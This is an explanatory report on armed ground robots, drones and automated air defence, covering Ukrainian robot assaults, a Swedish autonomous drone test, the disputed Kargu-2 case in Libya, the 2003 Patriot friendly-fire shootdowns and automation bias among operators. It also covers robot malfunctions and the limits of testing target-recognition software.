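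Arming steps are another safeguard. An explosive charge may stay inert until a soldier has removed a pin, the drone has flown a minimum distance and an operator has switched on the fuse. These steps mainly protect the launch crew, but they can also prevent an attack if any one of them is not completed.

An abort order works only if it arrives in time. Suppose a drone dives at 30 metres a second, and one second passes between the pilot noticing a mistake and the drone turning away. If something unexpected appears in the last 30 metres, the pilot can't turn the drone away in time. A tracked robot moving at walking pace is much easier to stop, though an abort order can't stop bullets it has already fired.

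In the Russian surrender of July 2025, operators could hold some of their robots back because they had a working link, which they could not have done with a munition that had none. According to Deccan Herald, each of the remotely controlled robots carried 66 pounds (30 kilograms) of explosives. One drove in and blew itself up while the others stayed back and watched the position, giving the two Russians inside time to surrender.

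### Why jamming moves decisions on board

A jammer drowns out the operator's signal with a stronger one on the same frequency. It usually has the advantage because it is closer to the drone, and received radio power falls with the square of the distance. If the operator is ten kilometres from the drone and the jammer is 500 metres from it, and both transmit at equal power in open air, the jammer's signal arrives (10,000 ÷ 500)² = 400 times stronger. Directional antennas and frequency changes can make up part of the difference. But jammers tend to be near whatever they protect, so the link is weakest just as the drone reaches its target.

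It is unclear whether jamming affects ground robots more than aircraft. Kirichenko writes that ground robots are harder to jam than aerial drones. Channel 24's *Первый в истории штурм с использованием исключительно роботов* reports that terrain and vegetation make radio conditions considerably harder on the ground. Both could be right, since a hill that blocks the operator's signal may also block the jammer's. A Ukrainian sergeant who works with ground robots told United24 Media, in *Ukraine’s First Robot-Only Assault*, that jamming affects them much as it affects FPV drones, and that the longer answer is classified.

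Before armies hand any control to software, they can try to keep the operator's link to the robot working. Noone (2026) reports in *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine’s front line* that the satellite internet service Starlink has given Ukrainian crews more reliable connections than ordinary radio. Robert Tollast of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, told Noone that the service is "not impervious" to jamming, and Noone reports that Russia is working with China on ways to block it. Starlink can also cut off users, as it did with the Russian military in February 2026. Optical fibre is immune to radio jamming, but it catches on trees and breaks, so Ukraine wants several kinds of link on each vehicle, according to 24h's *Ukraine tung 28 robot lao vào phòng tuyến Nga* (2026).

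Terminal guidance protects a drone from jamming at the end of its flight, but not if the link is cut before the pilot has found a target. The drone must then turn back or search for a target itself. A designer who wants it to finish the mission has to add onboard navigation that works without satellite signals, then software that detects and identifies vehicles, and finally a rule for choosing among them. Together, these additions to counter jamming turn a guided drone into an autonomous weapon. The designer could instead stop before adding all three and accept that some drones will return without attacking.

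Ground robots are further from autonomy because they struggle to drive themselves. Noone reports that sensors for autonomous navigation are getting cheaper, but machine vision still works poorly on the churned-up ground between the front lines. Tollast expects Ukraine to solve the problem eventually.

### The Ukrainian assaults

The assault near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, in December 2024 was Ukraine's first with no infantry in the attacking force. Kyiv Independent's *Inside Ukraine's historic first all-drone assault on Russian positions* (2025) reports that the force had around 30 drones, supported by fewer than 100 soldiers. The commander of the Khartiia Brigade gave the units a week to organise the assault. They rehearsed three times and moved the drones to their starting points 48 hours beforehand. They used no swarm technology, so each drone had its own pilot. The pilots worked from different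 locations and followed the fighting on a shared video feed.

Planners did much of the thinking before the robots moved. United24 Media reports that they mapped exact routes from high-resolution images and updated them almost daily, because a rainstorm could change the ground. The brigade also wanted to see how its robots would withstand jamming, and its officers said they lost none to it. One robot got stuck in mud on its way back. Infantry took the position after the attack.

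These details come almost entirely from the brigade. The number of drones is also uncertain. According to 404 Media, the Wall Street Journal reported 50 aerial drones alone. The Journal's reporters watched footage that Ukraine had provided. But none of the accounts describes the robots choosing a target.

The robot that held a position for 45 days in late 2025 also had people nearby. Its firing position was in a wood, and its crew controlled it from the other side of an open field, according to Verkkouutiset's *Robotti piti kiinni etulinjan asemista yli 40 päivää*. The robot drove back to the crew for ammunition and charging, so the position must have been empty at times unless another robot relieved it. The unit steers such robots with PlayStation 5 controllers and similar devices because they are cheap and reliable, and anyone who has played video games can use them. One of the unit's officers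 said that driving and shooting are easy and planning the mission is the hard part. The robot's endurance is evidence of good logistics and a stable link rather than of independent judgement.

In July 2026 Ukraine's 33rd Separate Assault Regiment attacked two houses with armed robots near Dobropillya and killed the five Russians inside, according to the regiment's statement in Gwara Media (2026). According to Noone, human operators controlled three aerial drones and two ground robots armed with heavy machine guns. RBC-Ukraine likewise reports that soldiers steered the ground robot remotely and opened fire themselves.

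The regiment was using the Droid TW 12.7. According to Razomua.media's *Instead of an assault group — a robot*, the robot can connect through Starlink, a mobile phone network or a mesh network of radios that relay the signal. The regiment has not disclosed whether its gunners aimed by hand or used the robot's AI-assisted aiming. If they used AI assistance, the robot would have kept the barrel on target, but people still decided when to shoot, according to RBC-Ukraine.

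The two sides may also disagree about how the attack ended. A battalion commander in the regiment said that all the ground robots returned undamaged, according to Kramarenko's *The Ukrainian military has shown ground robots armed with machine guns*. On 11 July the Russian defence ministry claimed to have destroyed two machine-gun robots in Zaporizhzhia region, to the south-west. The ministry may have meant another attack, but RBC-Ukraine's *Russian forces attempt push on Ukraine's Dobropillia with truckload of troops* (2026) reported that in February the same regiment was fighting near a different Dobropillia, in Zaporizhzhia, so some outlets may have confused the two places.

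The details of the 28-robot attack near Lyman are even less certain. Axe (2026), in *Роботи замість піхоти*, calls it the largest confirmed attack of its kind, although Ukraine's command had not confirmed it. Axe dates it to 30 October or shortly before, while Defence24 gives 28 October, based on Russian material. The Russians appear to have spotted the robots from a distance in daylight and destroyed them with FPV drones. Axe notes that the Russian video doesn't show whether any robot got close enough to attack.

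Channel 24 describes the 28 robots as remotely controlled, and nobody has published evidence that they chose targets. None of these accounts attributes the failure to a software fault or a lost link. The robots were slow and in the open, which made them easy targets for drones that also had human pilots.

### The Swedish test

Software chose the target in a test at Karlskoga, Sweden, in January 2026. A small drone from BAE Systems Bofors, running software from the Swedish company Scaleout Systems, flew over a snow-covered range and found several objects. It ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, flew to it and dropped an explosive. TechRadar reports that nobody intervened between the start of the mission and the strike.

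People still drew the map, set the limits of the mission and pressed the button that began it. A pilot stood by and the drone stayed connected throughout, so this was supervised autonomy.

TechRadar concludes that such a drone could do all this without a data link, and the software may well not have needed one. But the link stayed up, so the test did not show how the drone would behave under jamming or if the link failed halfway through an attack. Snow also makes dark vehicles easier to see. The published account does not establish how many runs the company made, or whether the range contained decoys or civilian vehicles that the drone had to leave alone. BAE's release about the event doesn't mention the strike. The test is good evidence that a small drone can carry out the whole sequence once, on a prepared range, but much weaker evidence that anyone could rely on it in a battle.

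### The Kargu-2 in Libya

Many articles name Libya as the place where a drone first hunted people by itself. The claim comes from two paragraphs in a March 2021 report by the United Nations Panel of Experts on Libya, which monitored the arms embargo and other sanctions. In its account of the 2020 retreat of forces loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar, the panel wrote that uncrewed combat aircraft, or lethal autonomous weapons "such as" the Kargu-2, had hunted down and "remotely engaged" convoys and retreating fighters. It added that the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack without needing a data connection to the operator, a capability it called "fire, forget and find".

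The word "find" is the strongest evidence for autonomy, because a drone that merely follows a target its pilot has marked does not have to find anything. But the passage describes what the weapons could do and does not identify any strike in which a Kargu-2 found its own target. The panel gave no date, place or victim for such a strike, and published no flight log or software setting. Because the sentence about the convoys covers several kinds of aircraft and munition, it does not establish that a Kargu-2 killed anyone. "Remotely engaged" would be an odd description of an attack without an operator, though the panel may have meant only "from a distance".

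STM, the drone's Turkish manufacturer, disputed the interpretation that it had acted autonomously. The company's chief executive said in 2021 that the drone cannot select and attack a target unless an operator presses the button. STM had an interest in saying so after the bad publicity, and had earlier promoted the drone's onboard image processing and machine learning. The chief executive was also describing the product in general, included no records from Libya in the reply, and did not say how much the operator must know about the target when pressing the button.

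At most, the public evidence shows that somebody probably used Kargu-2 drones in Libya and that the panel believed they could attack without a data link to an operator. The drones may have attacked people autonomously, and STM's denial does not rule this out, but nobody has shown that it happened.

### What outsiders can learn about a single strike

Most public evidence about a strike is video, which is much better at showing what a weapon hit than who or what chose the target. A box around a vehicle looks the same whether the pilot or the software drew it. If the picture breaks up before impact, the drone may have finished the attack alone, or the pilot may have lost the picture but kept control. Editors can also cut the moment when someone approved the attack.

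An engineer can identify a drone's model from its wreckage, and sometimes its processor and camera. The engineer can then work out what the drone might have been able to do, but the mode its crew used would be in the software settings, if those survived.

Written descriptions are unreliable because writers use "autonomous" loosely. News Anyway reports that Ukrainian robots with the Burya turret can be "driven autonomously" towards Russian positions, but in the same article an executive of the turret's maker says that two operators drive the vehicle from 20 to 50 kilometres away. The article also says the turret can operate autonomously for up to 48 hours, which probably refers to its battery. Channel 24 reports that ground robots dropped behind Russian lines start moving "autonomously" towards their targets, but does not explain what the software does and what is left to an operator.

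Labels such as "robot-only" also leave out the people involved. When Khartiia announced another attack without infantry, near Kupiansk, it said dozens of its members were behind the footage, including planners, operators and communications specialists, United24 Media reported. Armies and manufacturers have reasons to either overstate or understate a robot's autonomy. A company may promote autonomy to buyers worried about jamming, then emphasise the operator's role when critics ask who is responsible.

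Showing that a person took part in a strike is easier than showing that nobody did. A recording of an operator marking the target and receiving permission would be enough to show that a person was involved. To show that software chose the target, investigators would need the settings from before launch and a timestamped log of the detection, the choice of target, any approval and the loss of the link. Nobody has published such a log for any of the Ukrainian attacks described here or for the Kargu-2 in Libya.

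## What has gone wrong with armed robots and automated weapons?

The best-documented failures of automated weapons come from air defence. Investigators of shootdowns have had radar data, wreckage and crew testimony, but nobody has published such evidence for the strikes in Ukraine and Libya. The fullest record is of Patriot, an American air-defence system that shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three airmen.

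A Patriot battery consists of a radar, a crewed control station and missile launchers. In automatic mode, its software classifies objects on the radar, chooses targets and fires unless the crew stops it. This is supervised autonomy, although few people would call Patriot a robot. In semi-automatic mode, the software still classifies objects and chooses targets, but an operator must approve the launch.

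The two modes are adjacent on the engineer Thomas Sheridan's ten-level scale of automation, which *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) uses. If an operator approves whatever the computer suggests, both modes will produce the same result.

### The Tornado

Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Patriot missile hit a Royal Air Force Tornado at about 18,000 feet, killing the pilot and navigator instantly. The aircraft was returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait and had just begun its descent. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the inquiry.

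The Patriot crew had been watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when its screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmissions, flying straight at the battery. The battery queried the object through identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio system in which a friendly aircraft answers a coded signal, and received no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. It fired in self-defence, as the rules of engagement allowed.

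The inquiry found many contributory factors. The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered the many types in use worldwide, not just those Iraq was likely to have, and a descending Tornado met them. The Tornado's IFF had also failed, most likely because of a power fault that did not trigger a cockpit warning. An encrypted reply would have prevented the attack. Ground crew had tested the encrypted mode before the flight and found it working, but the board found no firm evidence that it answered any queries during the mission.

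The battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. The board counted this as a factor, although the codes would have made no difference if the Tornado's whole transponder had lost power. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working apart from its headquarters, not that the software was choosing targets.

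The board also concluded that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the crew had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and their training had not focused on spotting false alarms.

The American investigation was narrower. According to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a US military news release, it attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder and found that the crew had followed existing procedures. The British inquiry agreed that the crew had complied with the rules, but it also faulted the rules. The aircraft's broken IFF made it possible for the software to misidentify it, and the crew accepted the software's classification and fired.

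### The F-16 and the F/A-18

On 24 March a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. According to Fox News' *F-16 fires on Patriot missile battery*, the pilot fired back with an anti-radiation missile that damaged the battery's radar but caused no American casualties. The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory committee, wrote that the battery had been mistaken for an enemy air-defence system.

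The Los Angeles Times article *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* describes the radar lock as preparation for firing. Philip Coyle, a former Pentagon head of weapons testing, told the newspaper that the pilot had done the right thing. The lock alone does not establish that the Patriot's software had misclassified the F-16 or that the battery would have fired. The clearest error is that the pilot misidentified the battery, which was understandable because a radar had locked on to the aircraft.

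In the third incident, on 2 April, a Patriot missile killed Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot, near Karbala as he returned from a mission in an F/A-18. White had named avoiding Patriot missiles as one of his main concerns in his last email home, according to UPI (2003).

The most detailed account of what happened on the ground is *Patriot Wars* (2017) by John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who led the US Army Research Laboratory's study of the shootdowns. According to Hawley, after the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look at each target before a missile was launched. Crews therefore put the launchers on standby while leaving the batteries in automatic mode. The software could still decide to attack, but it could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready status.

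On 2 April, electromagnetic interference between radars produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare for a possible attack. The battalion's batteries were in automatic mode, which the director either did not know or had forgotten, so the system fired a launcher as soon as it became ready.

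The interceptor had no ballistic missile to hit. It was a PAC-3, a newer type that switches on its own radar seeker as it approaches the target, and in Hawley's reconstruction the seeker found White's aircraft instead. Hawley doubts that the launch crew ever knew for certain that they had attacked an F/A-18.

Central Command's account differs from Hawley's later one. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), the military investigation concluded that operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet itself for an Iraqi missile. Hawley's earlier papers also say that Patriot misclassified the F/A-18. The accounts imply different causes, since a false track produced by interference is a sensor malfunction, while a real aircraft with the wrong label is a misidentification. Hawley's later version explains more of the sequence,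 but the complete investigation would be needed to settle the cause.

The Patriot did not act against an order in either version. It received an instruction to make its launchers ready and did what its settings prescribed, but the tactical director expected the command to have a different effect. The arrangement meant to give people a second look had turned a routine preparatory order into permission to fire.

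An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, saying there had been enough evidence to abort the missile after launch. Hawley thought this unfair because the board was judging in hindsight, and the crews had done what they had been taught in training and by their commanders.

### Two wrong engagements out of eleven

American Patriot units made 11 engagements in the 2003 war, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft. Hawley (2007) calculates in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* that friendly fire made up 18 per cent of these engagements. This is not the percentage of friendly aircraft flying past a battery that were fired on.

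Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights in the 30 days of major combat, and two were shot down, or roughly one for every 20,000 flights. The Defense Science Board adds that the region had about 60 Patriot batteries, so Patriot radars may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, which would make the errors extremely rare.

The two figures are compatible because there were so few real targets, with nine enemy missiles compared with about 41,000 friendly flights. If Patriot had shot down one friendly aircraft in every 4,500 flights, it would have hit about nine, and half of its engagements would have been friendly fire. A classifier that is rarely wrong can still produce a large share of false targets when nearly everything in the sky is friendly. Eleven engagements are also too few to predict the friendly-fire rate in another war.

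Patriot did well against missiles. It attacked all nine that threatened defended areas, and the Defense Science Board judges eight of the interceptions successful and the ninth probably successful. None of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. SpaceNews quoted an analyst at the Heritage Foundation, an American think tank, who said that the system had likely saved hundreds of lives and warned against changes that would slow future operations.

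### Undisciplined automation

Hawley's team began its study in 2004 because Major General Michael Vane, who was responsible for the Army's air-defence school, wanted to know how Patriot crews had come to trust the machine so completely. The team's diagnosis starts with "undisciplined automation", meaning that designers automated functions, and the Army put them into use, without enough regard for how this would affect the operators.

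The designers automated whatever they could and left the rest to the operators. According to Hawley's 2007 report, they paid little explicit attention to what those remaining tasks were, whether people could do them, how to train for them, or the effect on the reliability of the whole system, including its crew. An operator might watch a screen all day with nothing unusual happening, then have a minute to notice that the software had misidentified an aircraft, work out what it really was and intervene.

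The automatic mode of the Patriot air-defence missile system borrowed its engagement logic from Safeguard, an American anti-ballistic missile system of the 1970s. Safeguard was built to stop a nuclear attack at the edge of space, where there were few friendly objects to confuse it and hesitation could have been catastrophic. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft also fly. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, its crews were instructed not to use the automatic mode.

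During the 1991 Gulf War, air defence crews switched to automatic against Iraqi Scuds because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for an operator to manage every step. The apparent success made the Army more confident, although there were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 warning about automation in air defence and says he got nowhere with it. Operational tests also showed that the software sometimes misclassified targets, but crew training did not include this information.

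The Army's board of inquiry criticised that training for "rote drills". Crews practised setting up the equipment and following fixed procedures until they did both well, which convinced them and their commanders that they were ready. They had much less practice with targets that did not fit the pattern. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key posts in the control station and at battalion headquarters, and it had reduced its crews' training and experience after the 1991 war.

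Hawley had an interest in showing that the 1992 warning was right, and the general conclusions come largely from the same small team. But in May 2004, before Hawley's team finished its work, the British inquiry had already reported that operators habitually trusted the system. The Defense Science Board, which had access to classified material, also found that operators had learned to trust the software, and that the largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks better than conditions over Iraq. It also blamed the poor performance of encrypted IFF and weak data links between air-defence systems. Crew training therefore explains much of what went wrong, but better-trained crews would still have had faulty information about what was in the air.

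A spokesman for Raytheon, which makes Patriot, told SpaceNews that the Defense Science Board's findings confirmed that the system had performed as designed. That may be true, but it does not address Hawley's objection, which is to how the human role was designed.

The remedies had drawbacks too. After White's death, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, without approval from its controllers. Getting approval often took too long to stop a ballistic missile, but no more arrived, so the restriction was never tested in combat. The Army later added a setting called Weapon Safe, which requires the operator to consent explicitly to each engagement. *Not by widgets alone* (2011), an article by Hawley in Armed Forces Journal, describes the setting as a replacement for putting launchers on standby.

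The Army also taught crews to question the software's classification, but Hawley wrote in 2017 that errors like those of 2003 still occurred in operational tests, particularly when a test departed from its script. Hawley accepts that a large salvo of missiles could overwhelm a crew that had to approve every shot. Automatic mode has a proper use, but commanders have to know when conditions suit it.

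### Automation bias on Patriot and Aegis

Hawley attributes the failures partly to automation bias among operators. An operator may stop monitoring closely because the system has been right for so long, and so miss signs that something is wrong. Or the operator may have the time and authority to reject a recommendation but accept it because it came from the machine. Either way, the operator does little to catch the system's errors. Hawley concludes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automated, whatever mode it is set to.

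The US Navy's Aegis, the radar and weapon-control system on American cruisers and destroyers, can do much the same work as Patriot. Both systems can identify a target, recommend an attack or launch missiles without further human action while an operator watches. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, compared how the Army used Patriot with how the Navy used Aegis.

Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors take part in identifying a radar contact, and they can do this manually even when the system is in an automatic mode. A 1991 Navy training manual included a warning that the IFF equipment might not be working properly. CSET describes the Army's approach as a bias towards the system and the Navy's as a bias towards the human. Because the machines are so similar, the comparison suggests that much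 of the tendency to defer to them comes from training and doctrine. However, the comparison is not a controlled experiment, since ships and land batteries face different threats, have different crews and see different amounts of friendly traffic.

The Navy's approach has also failed. In July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing 290 people. Aegis correctly showed a civilian airliner climbing after take-off, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian boats and had been warned of an attack that weekend, reported a descending military aircraft. Trusting the system more would have saved the passengers. Crews therefore need to know when to trust the software, which is harder to teach than general suspicion or general confidence.

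### Friendly fire since 2024

A more recent inquiry concerns another Aegis cruiser, USS Gettysburg. On 22 December 2024, it shot down an F/A-18F from the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman over the Red Sea and fired at a second. Both crew members of the first jet ejected and survived. The carrier's group had entered the Red Sea a week earlier and had been fighting off drones and cruise missiles launched by the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen.

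The Washington Times (2025) reports that the USS Gettysburg's identification friend or foe (IFF) system had malfunctioned, and that the sailors who took over at a shift change did not know. The returning jets appeared on their screens as unknown contacts, although other data indicated they were friendly. In The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the pilot said the second missile passed "one to two plane lengths" behind its target.

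The Navy released its findings in December 2025. According to The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*, the Navy blamed the shootdown on too little joint training between the cruiser and the carrier group, weak cohesion across the group, and a lack of "forceful backup" on the ship, meaning that sailors did not challenge a bad decision strongly enough. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes a 152-page investigation that found a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment.

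The incident resembles the loss of the Tornado, except that the IFF fault was on the ship instead of the aircraft. In each case the crew received no friendly signal and took that as evidence of an enemy. The Navy's old manual covered this problem but was of limited help. Under its instructions, crews who got no IFF reply were to send friendly aircraft to look at the contact, and to assume it was an enemy if there was too little time. The published summary of the Gettysburg inquiry does not attribute the incident to an automatic decision to fire, so the case is best classed as human error after an equipment malfunction.

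On 1 March 2026 Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15E fighters over Kuwait, and all six crew members survived. Sources familiar with the initial military reports told the Wall Street Journal that the pilot of a Kuwaiti F/A-18 had fired three missiles at the jets, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump Humiliated by Allied Pilot* (2026). Early reports had assumed that ground-based missiles were responsible, and New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait* (2026) treated a Kuwaiti Patriot battery as the most likely cause and discussed the incident as a warning about AI systems.

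The pilot explanation has better support than the Patriot theory, though it rests on anonymous sources. Valduga (2026), in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*, reports that the US Congressional Research Service lists the three aircraft as friendly-fire losses. That listing confirms the outcome but does not establish whether faulty software, a bad identification or a breakdown in coordination caused it.

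### The SWORDS turret

People were also quick to blame the machine in the case of SWORDS, a remotely controlled robot with a machine gun. The US Army had sent three of these robots to Iraq in 2007.

In April 2008 Kevin Fahey, an Army official responsible for ground equipment, told a robotics conference that the gun on a SWORDS robot had started moving when nobody intended it to. The gun did not fire, and nobody was hurt. Popular Mechanics reported his remarks and suggested that the Army had withdrawn the robots. Other outlets turned this into a story about robots pointing their guns at American soldiers, with headlines about rebellion. A story about a rogue American drone spread in much the same way in 2023.

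Foster-Miller, the QinetiQ subsidiary that made the robots, replied that they were still in Iraq. It acknowledged three unintended movements, all before the Army certified the robot as safe in 2006. One came from a loose wire and another from a broken solder joint. In the third, a robot slid downhill after testers left it running on a steep slope for more than two hours and its motor overheated and shut off. Popular Mechanics published a correction.

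The explanation relies heavily on the company's account, and the company wanted to sell more armed robots, but it is still far more plausible than rebellion. A bad connection can move a gun on a motorised mount by sending current to the motor, and SWORDS had no software capable of planning an attack on its crew. These were serious malfunctions, since a turret that swings without a command could injure somebody or point a loaded gun in the wrong direction.

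### The South African gun and the Uran-9

On 12 October 2007, an Oerlikon GDF-005, a towed anti-aircraft gun with two 35 mm barrels, fired out of control during an exercise at an army training ground at Lohatlha, South Africa. It killed nine soldiers and injured 14. According to early accounts from the army, the gun had jammed and then started firing again while its barrels swung towards neighbouring positions.

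The GDF-005 can take aiming data from a radar and computer, so reporters soon asked whether software had killed the soldiers. Some lists of robot accidents still present the deaths as caused by software. South Africa's defence minister later attributed the accident to a mechanical failure in the gun. The evidence for a deadly malfunction is strong, because there were many witnesses and the casualties are undisputed, but there is only weak evidence of a software fault and none that the gun's computer had selected the soldiers as targets.

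The main problem with the Uran-9, a small Russian uncrewed tank, was its radio link. At a conference in 2018, a researcher from a Russian defence ministry institute described the results of the tank's trial in Syria. Operators had lost control of it for up to a minute on 17 occasions, and for up to an hour and a half on two more. In built-up areas they could control it from only about 300 to 500 metres away, far less than the advertised range. The researcher also reported trouble with the cannon, the sights and the running gear.

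The evidence about the Uran-9 is fairly good because an institution belonging to the robot's owner admitted embarrassing results. However, it is a short summary passed on by others, without logs of the individual episodes. "Lost control" here means that commands did not get through, and the reported findings include no attack that the robot made by itself. Its behaviour during the two long interruptions would have depended on its lost-link settings.

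### Drone boats and V-BAT

Uncrewed machines can also be dangerous without firing a weapon. In August 2025, Reuters reported on two accidents in the US Navy's tests of autonomous boats off California. In one, a software fault stalled a boat. While officials tried to fix it, a second drone boat ran into its side, jumped over the deck and landed in the sea. Saronic and BlackSea Technologies had built the two boats.

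In the other accident, a few weeks earlier, a crewed support boat was towing a BlackSea craft when the craft suddenly accelerated. The support boat capsized and its captain fell into the water, but was rescued. According to Reuters, the accidents resulted from software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' onboard systems and autonomy software from another supplier. The Navy afterwards paused a contract with L3Harris, one of the companies that provided autonomy software.

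A command or software state that reached the engine at the wrong time is a more ordinary explanation for the towing accident than a boat defying its crew. It points to a risk in buying the hull from one company and the autonomy software from another. Each part may work by itself while the two have conflicting information about whether the boat is under tow, under remote control or free to move, and on a boat carrying explosives that conflict could kill people.

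In 2026 Reuters also reported on crashes of the V-BAT, a reconnaissance drone that takes off and lands on its tail. Its maker, the American company Shield AI, has responded to the findings. A whistleblower alleges that people at the company concealed flaws in the drone. This allegation does not concern deception by the aircraft. The crashes are evidence about the drone's reliability, but they reveal little about how well software would choose targets.

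### The cases by cause

The table gives the most likely main cause of each case, with other causes where they contributed substantially.

| Case | What happened | Cause | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| USS Vincennes, 1988 | Crew shot down an airliner | Human error, despite correct data from Aegis | Strong on what Aegis displayed |
| Tornado, 2003 | Patriot crew fired at a returning jet | Misidentification by software, which the crew accepted; failed IFF | Strong: British and American inquiries |
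| F-16, 2003 | Pilot attacked a friendly Patriot radar | Misidentification by the pilot | Moderate: official statements, few details |
| F/A-18, 2003 | Patriot fired when launchers became ready | False track from interference, then human error over the mode; or misidentification of the jet | Strong on the outcome; accounts of the track differ |
| SWORDS, before 2006 | Unintended movements, no shot | Malfunction of wiring and motor | Moderate: mainly the maker's account |
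| South African gun, 2007 | Uncontrolled fire killed nine | Mechanical malfunction | Strong on the deaths, weaker on the exact fault |
| Uran-9, 2018 | Operators repeatedly lost control | Malfunction of the radio link | Moderate: Russian findings, no published logs |
| USS Gettysburg, 2024 | Crew shot down one jet and fired at another | Human error after an IFF malfunction | Strong: Navy investigation |
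| US drone boats, 2025 | Collision and a capsized support boat | Software malfunction and human error | Moderate: press investigation |
| F-15Es over Kuwait, 2026 | Kuwaiti forces shot down three jets | Probably human error by a fighter pilot | Weak on the cause: anonymous sources |
| V-BAT, reported 2026 | Crashes of a reconnaissance drone | Not established | Press investigation and a company response |

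## Why is their behaviour hard to predict, and what can testing show?

In Hawley's account of the 2003 F/A-18 shootdown, a Patriot launcher surprised its commanders while working normally. A weapon can therefore be reliable and still do things its crew doesn't foresee.

### Why a reliable weapon can surprise its owners

*The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), published by the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), distinguishes two kinds of predictability. It calls a system technically predictable if it performs in use as it did in testing, and operationally predictable if people can anticipate its individual actions.

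Suppose a munition searches a ten-kilometre square for tanks, and 999 of every 1,000 objects it attacks are tanks. If it keeps up that record in combat, it is technically predictable. The commander who launches it still doesn't know which tank it will hit, when, or who will be nearby. More tests would give a better estimate of the error rate, but they wouldn't show where the tanks will be.

The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) distinguishes knowing how a system works from knowing what outcome it will produce. For example, a person can know how a landmine's fuse works without knowing who will set it off. The ICRC adds that machine learning can make the process unpredictable as well as the outcome.

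Commanders make the outcome more predictable by setting limits before launch. The weapon's design also limits surprises, since a machine can only do what its hardware and software permit. Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues describe predictability as a spectrum in *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*. This complicates the Red Cross proposal to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons, because somebody would have to decide where on the spectrum the ban begins.

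### Scenes unlike the training data

Developers train an image-recognition network by showing it many labelled pictures and adjusting its internal numbers until its answers match the labels. The network learns whatever patterns in those pictures distinguish one label from another. If most of the tanks in the pictures stood in snow, the network may rely partly on the snow to recognise them, and may do worse when a tank is in a muddy field.

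Engineers call this problem distribution shift, meaning that the data a system encounters in use differ from its training data. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) warns that good benchmark results may not carry over to a drone in the air, and cites evidence that even models specialised for remote sensing imagery cope unevenly with such shifts. The problem is worse in war because useful data are hard to collect. UNIDIR concludes that autonomous systems may not always perform as well in real use as they did in tests.

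A European test shows how large the gap can be. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested eight families of publicly available detection models on 3,316 new video frames of people and vehicles, including Soviet-designed tanks. The best model reached an average precision of nearly 30 per cent. Average precision combines the share of objects a model finds with the share of its detections that are correct, and a detection counts only if the box around the object fits closely enough. A score of 30 per cent therefore doesn't mean that the model missed 70 per cent of the vehicles.

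The models had learned from public image collections rather than military ones, so the result is not an estimate for a fielded weapon either. Liezenga and colleagues conclude that military training data are still essential. The test was also easier than combat in one respect, because it put tanks, cars and vans into a single "vehicle" class. A model could therefore score well without being able to tell a tank from a car.

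Self-driving cars provide better evidence of what happens after deployment, since American companies must report their crashes. Cummings (2026), in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons*, sorts the Californian crashes of 2023 into four groups. Half involved a possible false detection, in which the car braked hard for an apparently nonexistent obstacle and was hit from behind. Another 33 per cent followed unexpected actions by other people, 10 per cent involved missed obstacles and 7 per cent involved bad plans. Developers had anticipated only the last two problems, which caused 17 per cent of the crashes.

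These are shares of crashes, so they don't show whether the cars crashed more often than human drivers. The 50 per cent figure is also partly an inference, because about 30 per cent of human drivers' crashes are rear-end collisions of the same kind. But the main finding, that the most common failures appeared only on real streets, is a serious warning for weapons, because an autonomous weapon that detects something that isn't there might shoot at it, whereas a car would brake.

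### Camouflage and spoofing

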